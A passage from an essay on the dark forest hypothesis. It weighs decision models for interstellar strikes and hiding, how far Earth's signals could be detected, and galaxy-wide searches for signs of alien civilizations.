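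which holds when w is below about 0.445. If the civilization thinks an unseen party is less likely than that to act, striking remains the better choice whatever else it believes about unseen parties. If it thinks one is more likely to act, there is some belief about what they would do that makes another course better.

The threshold is below one half in every case, because unseen parties could affect the outcome more than the known neighbour ever can. Unseen parties can remove the neighbour, and they can also punish one course and reward another. The threshold applies equally to arguments for collaborating with the neighbour or leaving it alone, so Dam recommends no course. A fairly small number of unseen civilizations can be enough to reach the threshold. If there are twenty, each with an independent 3% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 46%.

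The threshold for striking the aggressor falls from 0.471 over two later steps to 0.039 over two hundred, almost entirely because help is possible. Killing the aggressor gains the civilization only about seven steps on average, because other dangers would soon kill it anyway. A helper that removed those dangers could give it nearly 180 more. If the civilization could rule out help, the threshold over two hundred steps would be 0.474, about the same as over two. If a helper could raise its chance of surviving a step to at most 95%, the threshold would be about 0.30.

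Distance also raises the threshold by delaying any reply. Over six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if an unseen party can reply in the first step and 0.768 if none can reply before the fifth. A civilization that had searched its surroundings thoroughly would have good reason to use the higher figure, although it could never rule out having missed someone nearby.

The worst case is strange because it requires the unseen parties to be hostile to a civilization that defends itself and generous to one that doesn't. If they would attack it equally whatever it did, and never help, striking a known aggressor would still be at least as good as doing neither. Dam's result defeats arguments that ignore unseen parties, but a civilization with well-founded beliefs about how they behave could still have a good case for striking.

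Unseen parties can also make striking better than it looks. Dam describes a civilization that has located a harmless neighbour and must decide whether to strike it. A strong hostile civilization already knows where the first civilization is and has only one attack, which kills 99% of the time if the target is still there. A weak hostile civilization, whose attack kills only 10% of the time, doesn't know where the first civilization is. If the first civilization does nothing, the strong attacker fires at it. If it strikes the neighbour, it reveals itself to the weak attacker, which fires first. The strong attacker then has a slightly lower chance of finding its target alive, so it uses its attack on someone else.

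On average, the civilization is still there at the start of 1.97 of the seven steps if it does nothing and 4.87 if it strikes, although the neighbour was no threat and neither attacker had anything to fear from it. This result depends on the value of the strong attacker's alternative target falling within a narrow range. Attacking the civilization is worth 0.891 to the strong attacker if the weak one stays out of it and 0.803 if the weak one fires first, so the alternative must be worth something in between, and Dam uses 0.847. The example shows that drawing attention can protect a civilization even without helpers or threats, but it gives no reason to think that this happens often.

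### Hiding who fired

Witnesses can punish an attacker only if they know where it is, and they can see a strike without learning that. In Liu's novel, people on Earth see a star 50 light-years away explode but never find out who destroyed it. An attacker can therefore reduce the risk of exposure by making its strike hard to trace, by using rocks from the target's own system, or by launching from somewhere other than home.

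A relativistic projectile is hard for outsiders to see. If an impact with the energy of Chicxulub released all its energy as light within a minute, the target's star would look about 0.002% brighter from other systems for that minute. Launching the projectile might waste as much energy again, but spread over a day, the waste would be a hundred-millionth of the output of a star like the Sun. The projectile is fainter still in flight. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble could detect the heat of a Daedalus-type probe only 10 to 20 times as far away as the Sun, and an observer at the nearest star would be more than 10,000 times farther away than that. A laser powerful enough to boil oceans is easier to see. If the planet reflected a third of a beam carrying 1% of the Sun's output, its star would brighten by about 0.3% for a quarter of an hour, which today's planet-hunting telescopes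 could detect if they were watching at the time.

The victim is more likely to give the attacker away. A target that first sees a projectile at 0.9c from one light-day away has less than three hours before impact, probably too little to stop it but enough to broadcast the direction it came from. About 57,000 stars lie within 150 light-years, and a direction accurate to one degree would narrow the possible origins to about four.

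To avoid being traced, the attacker can use a faster projectile, which gives less warning, or make the projectile turn. A projectile that turned 10 degrees halfway would arrive from a direction 5 degrees away from its true origin, which would widen the search to about a hundred stars. With the fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, such a turn at 0.9c takes about 70 tonnes at launch for every tonne that arrives. For a projectile with the energy of the Chicxulub impact, the launch would use roughly nine years of a Type I civilization's energy, but less than a tenth of a second of a Type II civilization's. A strike that is hard to trace therefore requires a very fast projectile and, if the target is watching, far more energy than the impact releases.

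An asteroid from the target's own system leaves no trail between the stars, and the impact would look natural to anyone outside the system. But the attacker's machine has to stop in the system and work on the asteroid for years. Even if the victims have no telescopes yet, another civilization may have left automated sentinels there, which could see the machine at work and might capture it. Korhonen points out that a civilization a billion years old would have had time to put sentinels in most star systems.

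An attacker can send any avenger to the wrong place by launching from another system, but it first needs a base there with a launcher as powerful as the one at home. To launch a projectile with the energy of the Chicxulub impact within a year, a base as far from a Sun-like star as Earth is from the Sun would need collectors covering more area than Asia, assuming a sixth of the energy they collected reached the projectile. Building the base after finding a target takes too long. If construction delayed the strike by a century, any weapon would lose a third of its range against a target that disperses in 300 years.

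A base built in advance avoids the delay, but its inhabitants may stop obeying orders. Korhonen expects colonies to make their own decisions about war if travel and communication stay difficult, and these colonists would know who had ordered the strike. A base run by machines would avoid that problem, but would have to keep working for centuries without supervision.

Self-copying probes take this idea furthest. *Dark Forest Theories*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the makers could mask where the probes came from. A probe built from local material by another probe, itself built around a different star, has no flight path leading back to its makers, but it must also carry no record of their location and no instruction to report home. Such probes, like Brin's, have to be in place before their victims appear, so they can't help Liu's hunter, who has only just noticed a neighbour.

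## Whether a civilization can stay hidden

A civilization that nobody can find doesn't need to strike first, survive an attack or worry about witnesses. Where hiding works, it is safer than attacking because it provokes no one. How well it works depends on what other civilizations can see.

### When hiding beats revealing

Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* compares the two policies with a few quantities. Let λ_R be the probability that others find a civilization that reveals itself, and λ_H the lower probability that they find one that hides. Let ρ_D be the risk of extinction once they have found it, and ρ₀ the risk while they have not. M is again the loss from extinction, B is what contact would bring in trade or knowledge, and C is the cost of hiding. The expected losses are

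revealing: [λ_R ρ_D + (1 − λ_R)ρ₀]M − B

hiding: [λ_H ρ_D + (1 − λ_H)ρ₀]M + C

Subtracting one from the other shows that hiding is better when

(λ_R − λ_H)(ρ_D − ρ₀)M > B + C.

The first bracket is the fall in the chance of detection, and the second is the added risk of death once detected.

Suppose a civilization has a 50% chance of being discovered if it broadcasts and a 10% chance if it hides. With a base threat of 0.1 and strikes that work 90% of the time, discovery adds 9 percentage points to its risk of death if nobody else shoots. Hiding then lowers the risk by 0.4 × 9, or 3.6 points, so it is worthwhile if B + C is less than 3.6% of M. If strikes work only 30% of the time, hiding lowers the risk by 1.2 points. If strikes work 90% of the time but hiders have a 45% chance of discovery, it lowers the risk by less than half a point.

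The case for hiding requires only that some civilizations are hostile, M is large enough, and λ_H is lower than λ_R. If hiding doesn't affect detection, the left side is zero no matter how bad extinction would be.

In Ou's first simulation, with 10% of civilizations hostile, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to 5% or less in all twelve runs. In the second simulation, civilizations learn how dangerous the galaxy is by watching strikes. Newcomers have seen none, so they broadcast, and most die before they learn of the danger. Humanity is in the newcomers' position, since it transmitted for decades before anyone wrote about the risk.

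### How far away Earth's technology is visible

*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away each of Earth's signals could be detected by an observer with the best telescopes humanity has or is building. Most of the figures below come from that paper. The figure for airport radar comes from the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025), and the figure for a typical transmission to a spacecraft comes from *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (2025).

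| Signal | Greatest distance in light-years | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar for studying planets and asteroids | 12,000 | Only observers in a narrow beam |
| Airport radar | 200 | Observers the beams sweep past |
| Strongest transmissions to spacecraft | 65 | Only observers in the beam |
| Typical transmissions to spacecraft | 23 | Only observers in the beam |
| Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel, at its 1980 peak | 5.7 | Anyone, after 300 hours of observing |
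| Mobile phone networks | 4 | Anyone |
| City lights | 0.036 | Anyone |

The figure of 200 light-years for airport radar is the least certain. Sheikh and colleagues place the detection range of such radar between those of phone networks and spacecraft transmissions, which would mean between 4 and 65 light-years. The radar team announced its figure as a preliminary result, and in May 2026 one member still listed the full paper as in preparation.

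Apart from the beams, an observer with our instruments could notice us only from the very nearest stars, and could not see our cities from anywhere outside the solar system. The beams have not gone far. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) dates Earth's continuous, nearly omnidirectional radio emission to the 1940s, so it has passed about 9,000 of the galaxy's more than a hundred billion stars.

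However, a hunter could have much larger telescopes than ours. The distance at which a radio telescope can detect a given signal grows with the square root of its collecting area. An array a million times larger than the one Sheikh and colleagues assume would cover slightly more area than Belgium and could detect our phone networks from 4,000 light-years away. A hunter that can accelerate thousands of tonnes to nearly the speed of light could build such an array. To stay hidden from it, a civilization would have to stop emitting radio signals entirely.

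A civilization may also become harder to detect without trying to hide. In *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett describes how Earth has moved from a few powerful transmitters on narrow frequencies to millions of weak ones spread over wide bands. Most searches would mistake their signals for noise. Garrett still thinks that a very long observation with the next generation of telescopes could detect this kind of radio leakage from a Type I civilization about 330 light-years away, assuming that leakage grows in proportion to energy use. By the same calculation, Earth's present leakage would be detectable from about 10 light-years away.

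Pollution could also fade. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025) describes what Earth's air might contain a thousand years from now in ten scenarios. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope for the 2040s with a mirror 6 to 8 metres wide, might detect raised carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide in up to eight of them. In two, the air is the same as before agriculture, and only something as exotic as a telescope that uses the Sun's gravity as a lens could reveal the technology on the ground. So from a distance, a planet with technology can look like one that has only life.

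### The heat of a large civilization

Large energy use is much harder to conceal. The energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, which it must radiate away as infrared light. Humanity's waste heat is only about 1/6,000 of the solar energy that Earth absorbs and re-radiates, too little to stand out from the planet's natural infrared glow. A civilization that collected most of its star's light would turn the star into a strong infrared source.

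Suazo and Zackrisson (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, searched existing sky surveys for such sources. Among about 270,000 stars within 330 light-years, they found that at most one in 50,000, or about five stars, could have room-temperature collectors capturing 90% of the light. The limit is weaker for smaller fractions, because dust and distant galaxies produce similar signals. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to image two stars that seemed to give off too much infrared light, taking about eighteen minutes per filter, and found that the excess came from galaxies behind them. A civilization that captured only a few per cent of its star's light might go unnoticed among such false alarms, but only until someone looked closely.

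Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia–2MASS-selected stars?*, suggests that anyone able to build such collectors could probably mask them too. But the collectors would still have to radiate their heat. Radiating it at 30 degrees above absolute zero instead of 300 would take 10,000 times the area, and would only move the glow to longer wavelengths. Beaming it away from observers requires knowing where they all are. The straightforward way to hide the heat is to use less energy, but then C includes most of the energy the star could have provided.

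The energy supply that lets a Type II civilization strike with a tiny share of its energy also makes it one of the easiest to find, which is a problem for a hunter trying to stay hidden. A hunter could use less energy, since a Type I civilization needs only about six weeks of its energy to match the Chicxulub impact, but it would have to choose its targets more carefully.

### Two billion years of oxygen

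No civilization on Earth could have hidden that the planet has life. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which reacts with rocks and other gases and would disappear if living things did not keep replacing it. Sunlight turns some of it into ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light. A spectrum of Earth's light taken by a distant telescope would show a deep gap at wavelengths near 0.25 micrometres.

Oxygen became abundant in Earth's atmosphere about 2.3 billion years ago, according to Blunt, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) in *A Statistical Method for Constraining the Capability of the Habitable Worlds Observatory*. Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)* that oxygen may have dropped to a thousandth of its present level for much of the following billion years. The only sign of life that a telescope like the one NASA plans could detect may then have been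 the gap that ozone leaves in the planet's spectrum by absorbing ultraviolet light. For the past half billion years, Earth has been much easier to recognize as a living planet. Oxygen alone can form without life, but oxygen together with methane is very hard to explain without it, because the two destroy each other and methane lasts only about ten years in the air.

If the planned observatory works as its designers intend, humanity will be able to look for these signs on at least 25 planets around other stars, roughly 150 years after humanity's first radio transmission. A civilization capable of interstellar war should do far better. Earth has been oxygen-rich long enough for its light to cross the galaxy some 20,000 times. In terms of the inequality, λ_H equals λ_R for anyone who looks for life, and a planet's inhabitants cannot change that. Radio silence lowers only the chance that a hunter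 notices their technology.

### Why Earth is still here

By Liu's logic, a hunter has no reason to wait until a neighbour builds a radio before attacking. A planet of microbes can't shoot back, move or disperse, so it presents none of the difficulties of a technological target. Speed hardly matters, since the hunter has billions of years.

At the low strike cost in Ou's second simulation, a hunter should fire at a target that cannot reply if the chance that it will ever become a threat exceeds about 1 in 1,800. If the strike cost is a thousand times lower, the threshold falls to 1 in 1.8 million, and a cautious hunter could hardly be sure that the risk from a living planet was below that. The fewer resources travel and weapons require, the more planets such a hunter should sterilize, and the harder it is to explain why Earth has not been sterilized.

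If hunters hit each living planet once every hundred million years on average, the chance that a planet would go two billion years without being hit is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. If they came once every billion years, it would be about 14%. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) doesn't mention hunters, but it addresses the similar puzzle of why nobody has obviously interfered with life here if technological civilizations have been common. It concludes that either they have not been common or they deliberately leave us alone, which is known as the zoo hypothesis.

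These odds overstate the case, since only survivors can calculate them. But if strikes were frequent, most surviving observers should live on planets where intelligence evolved quickly, before a hunter struck. On Earth, more than two billion years passed between the first abundant oxygen and the first radio. That delay is evidence against frequent strikes, but only if evolution could easily have gone faster.

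Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that hunters wait for technology to appear before they strike. Most living planets may never produce a civilization, and sterilizing a planet takes about 10²⁹ joules, compared with 4 × 10²³ to kill the civilization on it. This gives a Type I hunter good reason to wait, because boiling one planet's oceans would use over 30,000 years of its energy. But a Type II hunter could do the same to a million planets with about eight years of its star's output, before losses in the launcher, so saving energy is a poor reason for it to wait. A hunter that waits must also notice a civilization and hit it before it disperses, which it can do only at fairly short range.

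Another reply is that the strike has not arrived yet. Humanity has used radio too briefly for its survival to be much evidence of whether hunters are listening for it. By 2300, hunters at any of some 80,000 stars would have had time to detect the broadcasts of the 1940s and hit Earth with a weapon travelling at 0.9c, so survival until then would be stronger evidence.

Hunters may also be rare or far away, which would be enough to explain why Earth has survived. But hunters too rare to have bothered Earth in two billion years would also have trouble stopping everyone else from spreading across the galaxy. If strikes take few resources, Earth's survival is best explained by hunters that ignore life and fire only at technology. That rule does not follow from Liu's premises, which give a cautious hunter every reason to strike before technology appears.

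### Predators and quiet species

Natural selection between planets might explain the silence even if no civilization works out that hiding is wise. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, an essay written in 2005, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) proposes that if life is common and encounters between species from different planets often end in extinction, the species that attract attention die out and the quiet ones remain. Some would be quiet out of prudence. Others might lack the "wit, gumption, or interest" to announce themselves, or take a form that predators don't recognize as life. Kent contrasts this with an earlier conjecture by Beatriz Gato-Rivera, in which all advanced civilizations deliberately choose to be undetectable. Selection is an improvement because it avoids Hart's objection that explanations of this kind need every civilization to agree.

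Kent points out that when a planet suddenly falls silent, observers may suspect that a predator has moved in. If the risk of discovery deterred all predators, noisy species would live on unharmed and the selection against them would stop. A predator could avoid suspicion by keeping the old transmitters running, but then the planet would still be noisy. Kent's answer to this difficulty is that species would differ in caution, so that some attack whatever they see, some watch for attackers, and some stay at home. Conspicuous species would then be much rarer in the galaxy, though not absent.

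Kent adds a motive for killing that Liu's argument lacks. A species that only wants to stay hidden may destroy a noisy neighbour, even one that poses no threat itself, because the noise could draw predators to the area.

How quiet the galaxy becomes depends on how fast the predators work. Suppose a new noisy species appears within our view once every 100,000 years. If predators silence each one within 1,000 years, the chance that we could hear one today is about 1%. If they take 100,000 years, we should expect to hear one at any given time. Selection therefore explains the silence only if predators are both widespread and quick. Such predators should have found Earth, because the oxygen in its atmosphere has been a detectable sign of life for two billion years. Kent's predators would have an added reason to come, since they want living planets as resources and not just as targets.

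### Keeping everyone quiet

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who wrote a 2018 book on the Fermi paradox, objects that lasting concealment needs total control of a society. A government would have to stop every faction, company, colony and enthusiast from transmitting, and every later government would have to want the same thing. If the chance of a detectable lapse were only 1% per century, the chance of at least one over 10,000 years would be 63%, so λ_H would end up much closer to λ_R than the hiders intended.

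Staying hidden gets harder as a civilization spreads. Living in many habitats is its best protection against a strike, but it also means that more people could reveal its position, and that they are years away from any authority that could stop them.

The objection is weaker if technology becomes quiet by itself, as Earth's partly has, because nobody then has to enforce silence. It also does not apply to Kent's selection argument, in which undisciplined societies break silence and die. But it counts heavily against the idea that civilizations stay hidden for millions of years by policy alone.

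### Sending messages on purpose

Humanity has deliberately signalled its presence to other stars. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message towards a star cluster in the constellation Hercules, and the later "Cosmic Call" messages went to stars 30 to 75 light-years away. The astronomer Martin Ryle, a Nobel laureate, protested against the Arecibo message and lobbied the International Astronomical Union to condemn it. The American diplomat Michael Michaud argued that sending it was a political act and needed political consideration.

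Kent's case against such messages rests on a conditional probability, the chance that aliens would harm us if they received one. The chance that aliens exist is irrelevant, because a message can matter only if somebody receives it. Kent doubts that we can call the chance of harm negligible when any such aliens have chosen not to advertise themselves. Some supporters of messaging think that openness shows peaceful intentions. Kent replies that aggressors often don't care whether a weaker party is peaceful, and that our own history would give a careful observer little reason to trust us. Jared Diamond agreed that contact would be dangerous but thought the question was probably moot, because we are likely to be alone.

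Another defence of sending messages is that hostile aliens already know about us, so a message barely changes the odds. The detection distances partly support this. By the formula that Sheikh and colleagues use, telescopes like ours could detect the three-minute Arecibo message from about 1,000 light-years away. That is a hundred times farther than our ordinary leakage carries, but a small part of the roughly 25,000 light-years to the message's target. So a message mainly alerts civilizations with instruments like ours, and they could not launch a relativistic projectile. A civilization that could launch one could also build a telescope sensitive enough to detect our phone signals. The defence fails if a powerful civilization has not built such a telescope, or has overlooked us among a great many stars.

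Kent called for a ban on further messages. A ban would have to bind everyone with a large enough dish, so it faces Ćirković's problem on the scale of one planet.

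## Whether the hypothesis explains the silence

It is much easier to show that a civilization has reason to hide than to explain why the sky is silent. If other civilizations kept quiet, that would account for the failed radio searches. But explaining Fact A, Hart's observation that no visitors have settled here, also requires a reason why nobody has spread through the galaxy in the time available.

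### Whoever can strike can also settle

Hart thought there was ample time for settlers to cross the galaxy. At a tenth of light speed, with no delay for building new ships, they would take 650,000 years, according to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, calculate 26 million years, assuming a stop every four light-years and a thousand years to build up each new colony. If the first civilization appeared five billion years ago, as they assume, settlers could have crossed the galaxy 192 times in succession since then.

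Nearly all of those 26 million years go on the stops, so slow ships do almost as well as fast ones. At a hundredth of light speed the crossing takes about 35 million years. A settler can therefore travel slowly, whereas Liu's hunter has to arrive before its target grows up, and speed takes a lot of energy. At equal speeds a weapon takes less energy than a settler of the same weight, because it doesn't have to stop. At the speeds each of them needs, the advantage often goes the other way:

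| Launch | Energy | Launches for the energy of one strike |
|---|---|---|
| Projectile at 0.9c with the energy of the Chicxulub impact | 4 × 10^23 J | 1 |
| 500-tonne self-copying probe that travels at 0.1c and stops | 7 × 10^20 J | about 570 |
| Million-tonne ship that travels at 0.01c and stops | 5 × 10^21 J | about 80 |
| Million-tonne ship that travels at 0.1c and stops | 1.5 × 10^24 J | about a quarter |

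These figures are for settlers who brake with the fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, and they exclude losses in the launcher. A civilization that could easily launch a strike could instead send hundreds of probes, or dozens of ships each as heavy as ten aircraft carriers. The hypothesis needs striking to be easy and settling not to be worthwhile, and energy requirements alone don't produce that combination. If travel took so much energy that nobody could settle, nobody could strike either, and fear would not explain the silence.

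The range might instead exist because no crew or machine can build a working industry from the raw material of another planetary system, however easy the trip. Civilizations could then throw projectiles at one another but never settle other systems. This is consistent and would help the hunters, since their victims could disperse only around their own stars. But it would also explain Fact A without any hunters. Hunters would be needed only to explain the lack of signals, which is weaker evidence than Fact A.

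### Colonies as rivals

A better reply from defenders of the hypothesis is that civilizations could settle other stars but are afraid to. A colony several light-years away makes its own decisions, and its parent civilization can't know its intentions any better than a stranger's. On Liu's premises, founding a colony therefore creates a possible enemy nearby that already knows the parent's location.

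Whether this fear should keep a civilization at home depends on whether it cares about the survival of its home world or of its species. Suppose that strangers have a 10% chance of destroying any given world, and that a colony has a 5% chance of destroying its parent. Without a colony, the home world and the species both have a 90% chance of surviving. With one, the home world's chance falls to 85.5%, but the chance that at least one of the two worlds survives rises to over 98%. A government that cares only about its own planet would therefore forbid a colony that improves the species' chances.

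The fear is also weakest at the distances that matter for settlement. In Ou's model of repeated dealings, two civilizations that discount the future by 1% a year can stay at peace up to about 35 light-years apart, and a first colony would probably be closer than that. A colony would also share a language and a history with its parent civilization, unlike the strangers in Liu's scenario.

Even if every government refused to found colonies, some citizens might leave anyway. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue that, in Earth's history, species, cultures and organizations that expand into empty territory have tended to replace those that don't, whatever their motives. Halting an expansion in one place rarely halts it everywhere, and coordination gets harder with distance. To prevent expansion, every fearful civilization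 would have to stop every group of its emigrants for as long as it lasted.

Rivalry between colonies doesn't obviously slow expansion either. Centauri Dreams (2012) describes a model by Hair and Hedman in which colonies at the frontier compete intensely for new worlds, while others slow the advance by turning back to fill the gaps. Versions of the model with less competition also implied that the expansion should have reached us. However, the colonies in this model don't exterminate one another.

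Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer simulated civilizations fighting over planets in a galaxy of 200 worlds. The dominant civilizations left large gaps in which small ones survived. These gaps formed because planets ran out of attempts to send colonists or had no suitable neighbours, not because of fear. Earth could lie in such a gap, but a galaxy with dominant civilizations in it would hardly be silent.

If fear does not keep everyone at home, the hunters have to stop those who leave.

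### How reliable the hunters must be

As Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, silencing 99% of civilizations would not be enough. The share that would be enough depends on how many civilizations there have been. For an even chance that not one has got through, each must independently fail with this probability:

| Civilizations in the galaxy's history | Share that must be silenced |
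|---|---|
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99993% |

Civilizations are common under the hypothesis, which puts it towards the bottom of the table. The astrophysicist Moiya McTier makes the same objection less formally. She tells Andrews that most intelligent species would contain groups that behave differently, some of them curious, and that one group's greeting would light a campfire in the forest. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that another civilization would silence the sender, but then some civilization would have to be close enough to do so every time.

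If a civilization disperses within 300 years of its first radio transmissions, a weapon travelling at 0.9c can reach it in time only from within about 142 light-years. If hunters were scattered at random through the galaxy, about 4.5 million would be needed for 99.9% of newcomers to have at least one within that range. If dispersal takes a thousand years, about 120,000 would be enough. Both figures assume that a hunter in range always detects the newcomer and never misses.

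Each hunter also had to survive being a newcomer. If newcomers typically broadcast before they learn of the danger, as humans did, and 99.9% of them die as a result, then about a thousand civilizations have died for every hunter now alive. A population of 4.5 million hunters would require about 4.5 billion newcomers, or one for every few dozen stars in the galaxy. The number falls if many species are quiet from the start, but then the hunters explain less of the silence.

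Deadly probes would be much more reliable, because with one already in every planetary system, no target would be out of range. This is the berserker version of the hypothesis, however, and a species that could put a probe in every system could also have settled them all.

### Perhaps there is nobody to silence

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think the silence that the hypothesis tries to explain may not be puzzling. The expectation of many civilizations usually comes from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. It estimates how many detectable civilizations the galaxy holds by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the number of years a civilization stays detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each factor, which treats very uncertain numbers as if they were known.

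A toy example shows how using a single estimate for each factor can mislead. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it holds none is around 10^−44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

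They then did the same with the real equation, giving each factor a range that reflects what scientists know. The most uncertain factor by far is how often life starts on a suitable planet, for which their estimates span a great many orders of magnitude. The average number of civilizations per galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before accounting for the silence, they put the probability that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

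Accounting for it raises both numbers. Finding no signals from a thousand nearby stars raises the first only to 53%, while the absence of settlers raises it to 99.6% and the second to 85%. The higher figures assume that some civilizations would have settled the galaxy if they existed, which the dark forest hypothesis denies.

The reliability of this result depends mostly on the range assumed for the rate at which life starts, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The result is fairly robust, though. With every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, there is still a 41% chance that there is no other civilization in the galaxy. Raising the typical rate at which life starts by ten orders of magnitude also changes little, because the range extends so far below it. This weakens the case for the dark forest hypothesis if that case rests mainly on the need to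 explain why aliens are quiet.

### Where the hunters are

Smith asks who does the killing if everyone is hiding. One answer is that a hunter can both hide and kill if it uses no more energy than a Type I civilization. This works for a hunter that still has rivals, but it is much harder to see why a hunter that has killed all the neighbours it knows of would go on living quietly on one planet.

A hunter might stay small and quiet because it fears neighbours it hasn't found. Dam doesn't assume a fixed list of civilisations, so even a victorious hunter can never rule them out. But Dam's model assumes that nobody can hide perfectly, because anything able to do damage takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero, so others can in principle detect it. A hunter that stays small and quiet therefore survives only if nobody looks carefully enough, whereas one that spreads to other stars survives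 even if somebody finds it.

Liu's reason is that other hunters would shoot any civilization that expanded. *Dark forest hypothesis*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes an alien in *Death's End* who thinks that those who do not fear the forest would "expand and attack without fear". Hunters would then keep others from expanding, but they would have to act early. At the pace that Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer assume, a civilization would have spread about 40 light-years after 10,000 years, across a region with roughly a thousand stars. If it had settled all of them, and each strike worked 99% of the time, the chance of destroying every colony would be about one in 23,000. A single civilization that got that far ahead, at any time in several billion years, could have gone on to fill the galaxy. A hunter is the most likely to do so, since it has the launchers and has just cleared the space around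 it.

Hanson and colleagues modeled civilizations that expand, which they call "grabby". Each appears at random, spreads in all directions at the same speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and stops only when it meets another. They estimate each of the model's three parameters from something we can observe.

The first parameter describes how the chance of a civilization appearing grows with time. If evolution has to complete n unlikely steps before a planet becomes uninhabitable, the chance of success by time T is proportional to T^n. Hanson and colleagues take n to be about 6, partly from the timing of events in Earth's history. Humans then look surprisingly early, because many stars will outlast the Sun by a factor of hundreds or more, and most civilizations should appear around them in the far future. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that grabby civilizations will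 soon have taken most of the universe, so a species like ours has to appear before they do. The date when humans appeared then gives the second parameter, how often grabby civilizations arise.

The third is their speed, estimated from the fact that we see none. If they expanded slowly, the regions they control should look larger than the full moon, and we should have noticed several. If they expand at more than about half the speed of light, the light that would reveal them arrives only shortly before they do, so they have already taken most of the places from which they could be seen. Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, adds that if there were a million very different civilizations, we would notice if just one spread across a billion light-years. On the model's estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants might meet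 one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

So the model predicts an empty sky without anyone hiding. It also makes a quiet galaxy full of hidden civilizations look improbable. With n = 6 and quiet civilizations that last a million years, Hanson and colleagues find that there would have to be more than ten million quiet civilizations for every grabby one before we should expect even one to be active in our galaxy now. For us to expect a thousand, the ratio would have to be above ten billion. Hunters could explain why so few civilizations become grabby, but at that ratio they would have to let through fewer than one in ten billion across the whole universe.

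The model is not strong evidence that grabby civilizations exist. It assumes that humans have some chance of producing one and that our date is typical of when they begin. If hunters stopped every expansion, there would be no grabby civilizations and the model would not apply. We would then need another explanation for why humans appeared so early, such as planets of small stars being poor places for life.

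### Searches for large-scale engineering

A civilization that had won control of its galaxy and used the energy of its stars would give off waste heat detectable from other galaxies. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, looked for this heat in 129 nearby galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's light from ultraviolet to infrared to distinguish the heat of ordinary dust from that of solar collectors, which also dim the starlight that powers them. Tests with artificial signals added to the data showed that the method could detect collectors capturing as little as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. They found no collectors in any of the 129 galaxies, and conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have collectors capturing a quarter of their starlight.

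Other searches cover more galaxies with less precision. The earlier G-HAT survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) lowers that upper limit to 1.7–2.9% for about 20,000 galaxies, counting all their infrared light as possible waste heat. Curtis and colleagues point out that these limits describe a typical galaxy and are not measurements of each one. The survey also leaves out galaxies with the colours of starbursts or active black holes, so it might miss a Type III civilization in one of them.

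In our own galaxy, Project Hephaistos identified seven Dyson sphere candidates among about five million stars. All seven are small, cool stars with excess infrared light. Zackrisson and colleagues traced the excess to background galaxies in two cases and think similar galaxies may account for all seven. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) found significant contamination in two more and suggestive evidence of it in a third. It found no obvious contamination in a fourth, but this means little because the same method had also missed the contamination in the two candidates where the Webb telescope later found it.

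All these searches look mainly for warm collectors. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilization trying to get the most computing from limited energy would release its waste heat at much lower temperatures, where submillimetre telescopes would detect it more easily than infrared ones. Curtis and colleagues describe a search for such cold waste heat in about three million galaxies. It found nothing, but it could detect only completely enclosed galaxies.

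Hunters that won and then expanded openly are therefore rare or absent in the galaxies we can examine. If each of those galaxies has its own dark forest, the hunters in every one must have stopped other civilizations from using much of the galaxy's starlight and also avoided using much of it themselves. We don't need to assume the same outcome in every dark forest if the galaxies are empty.

### What could count as evidence

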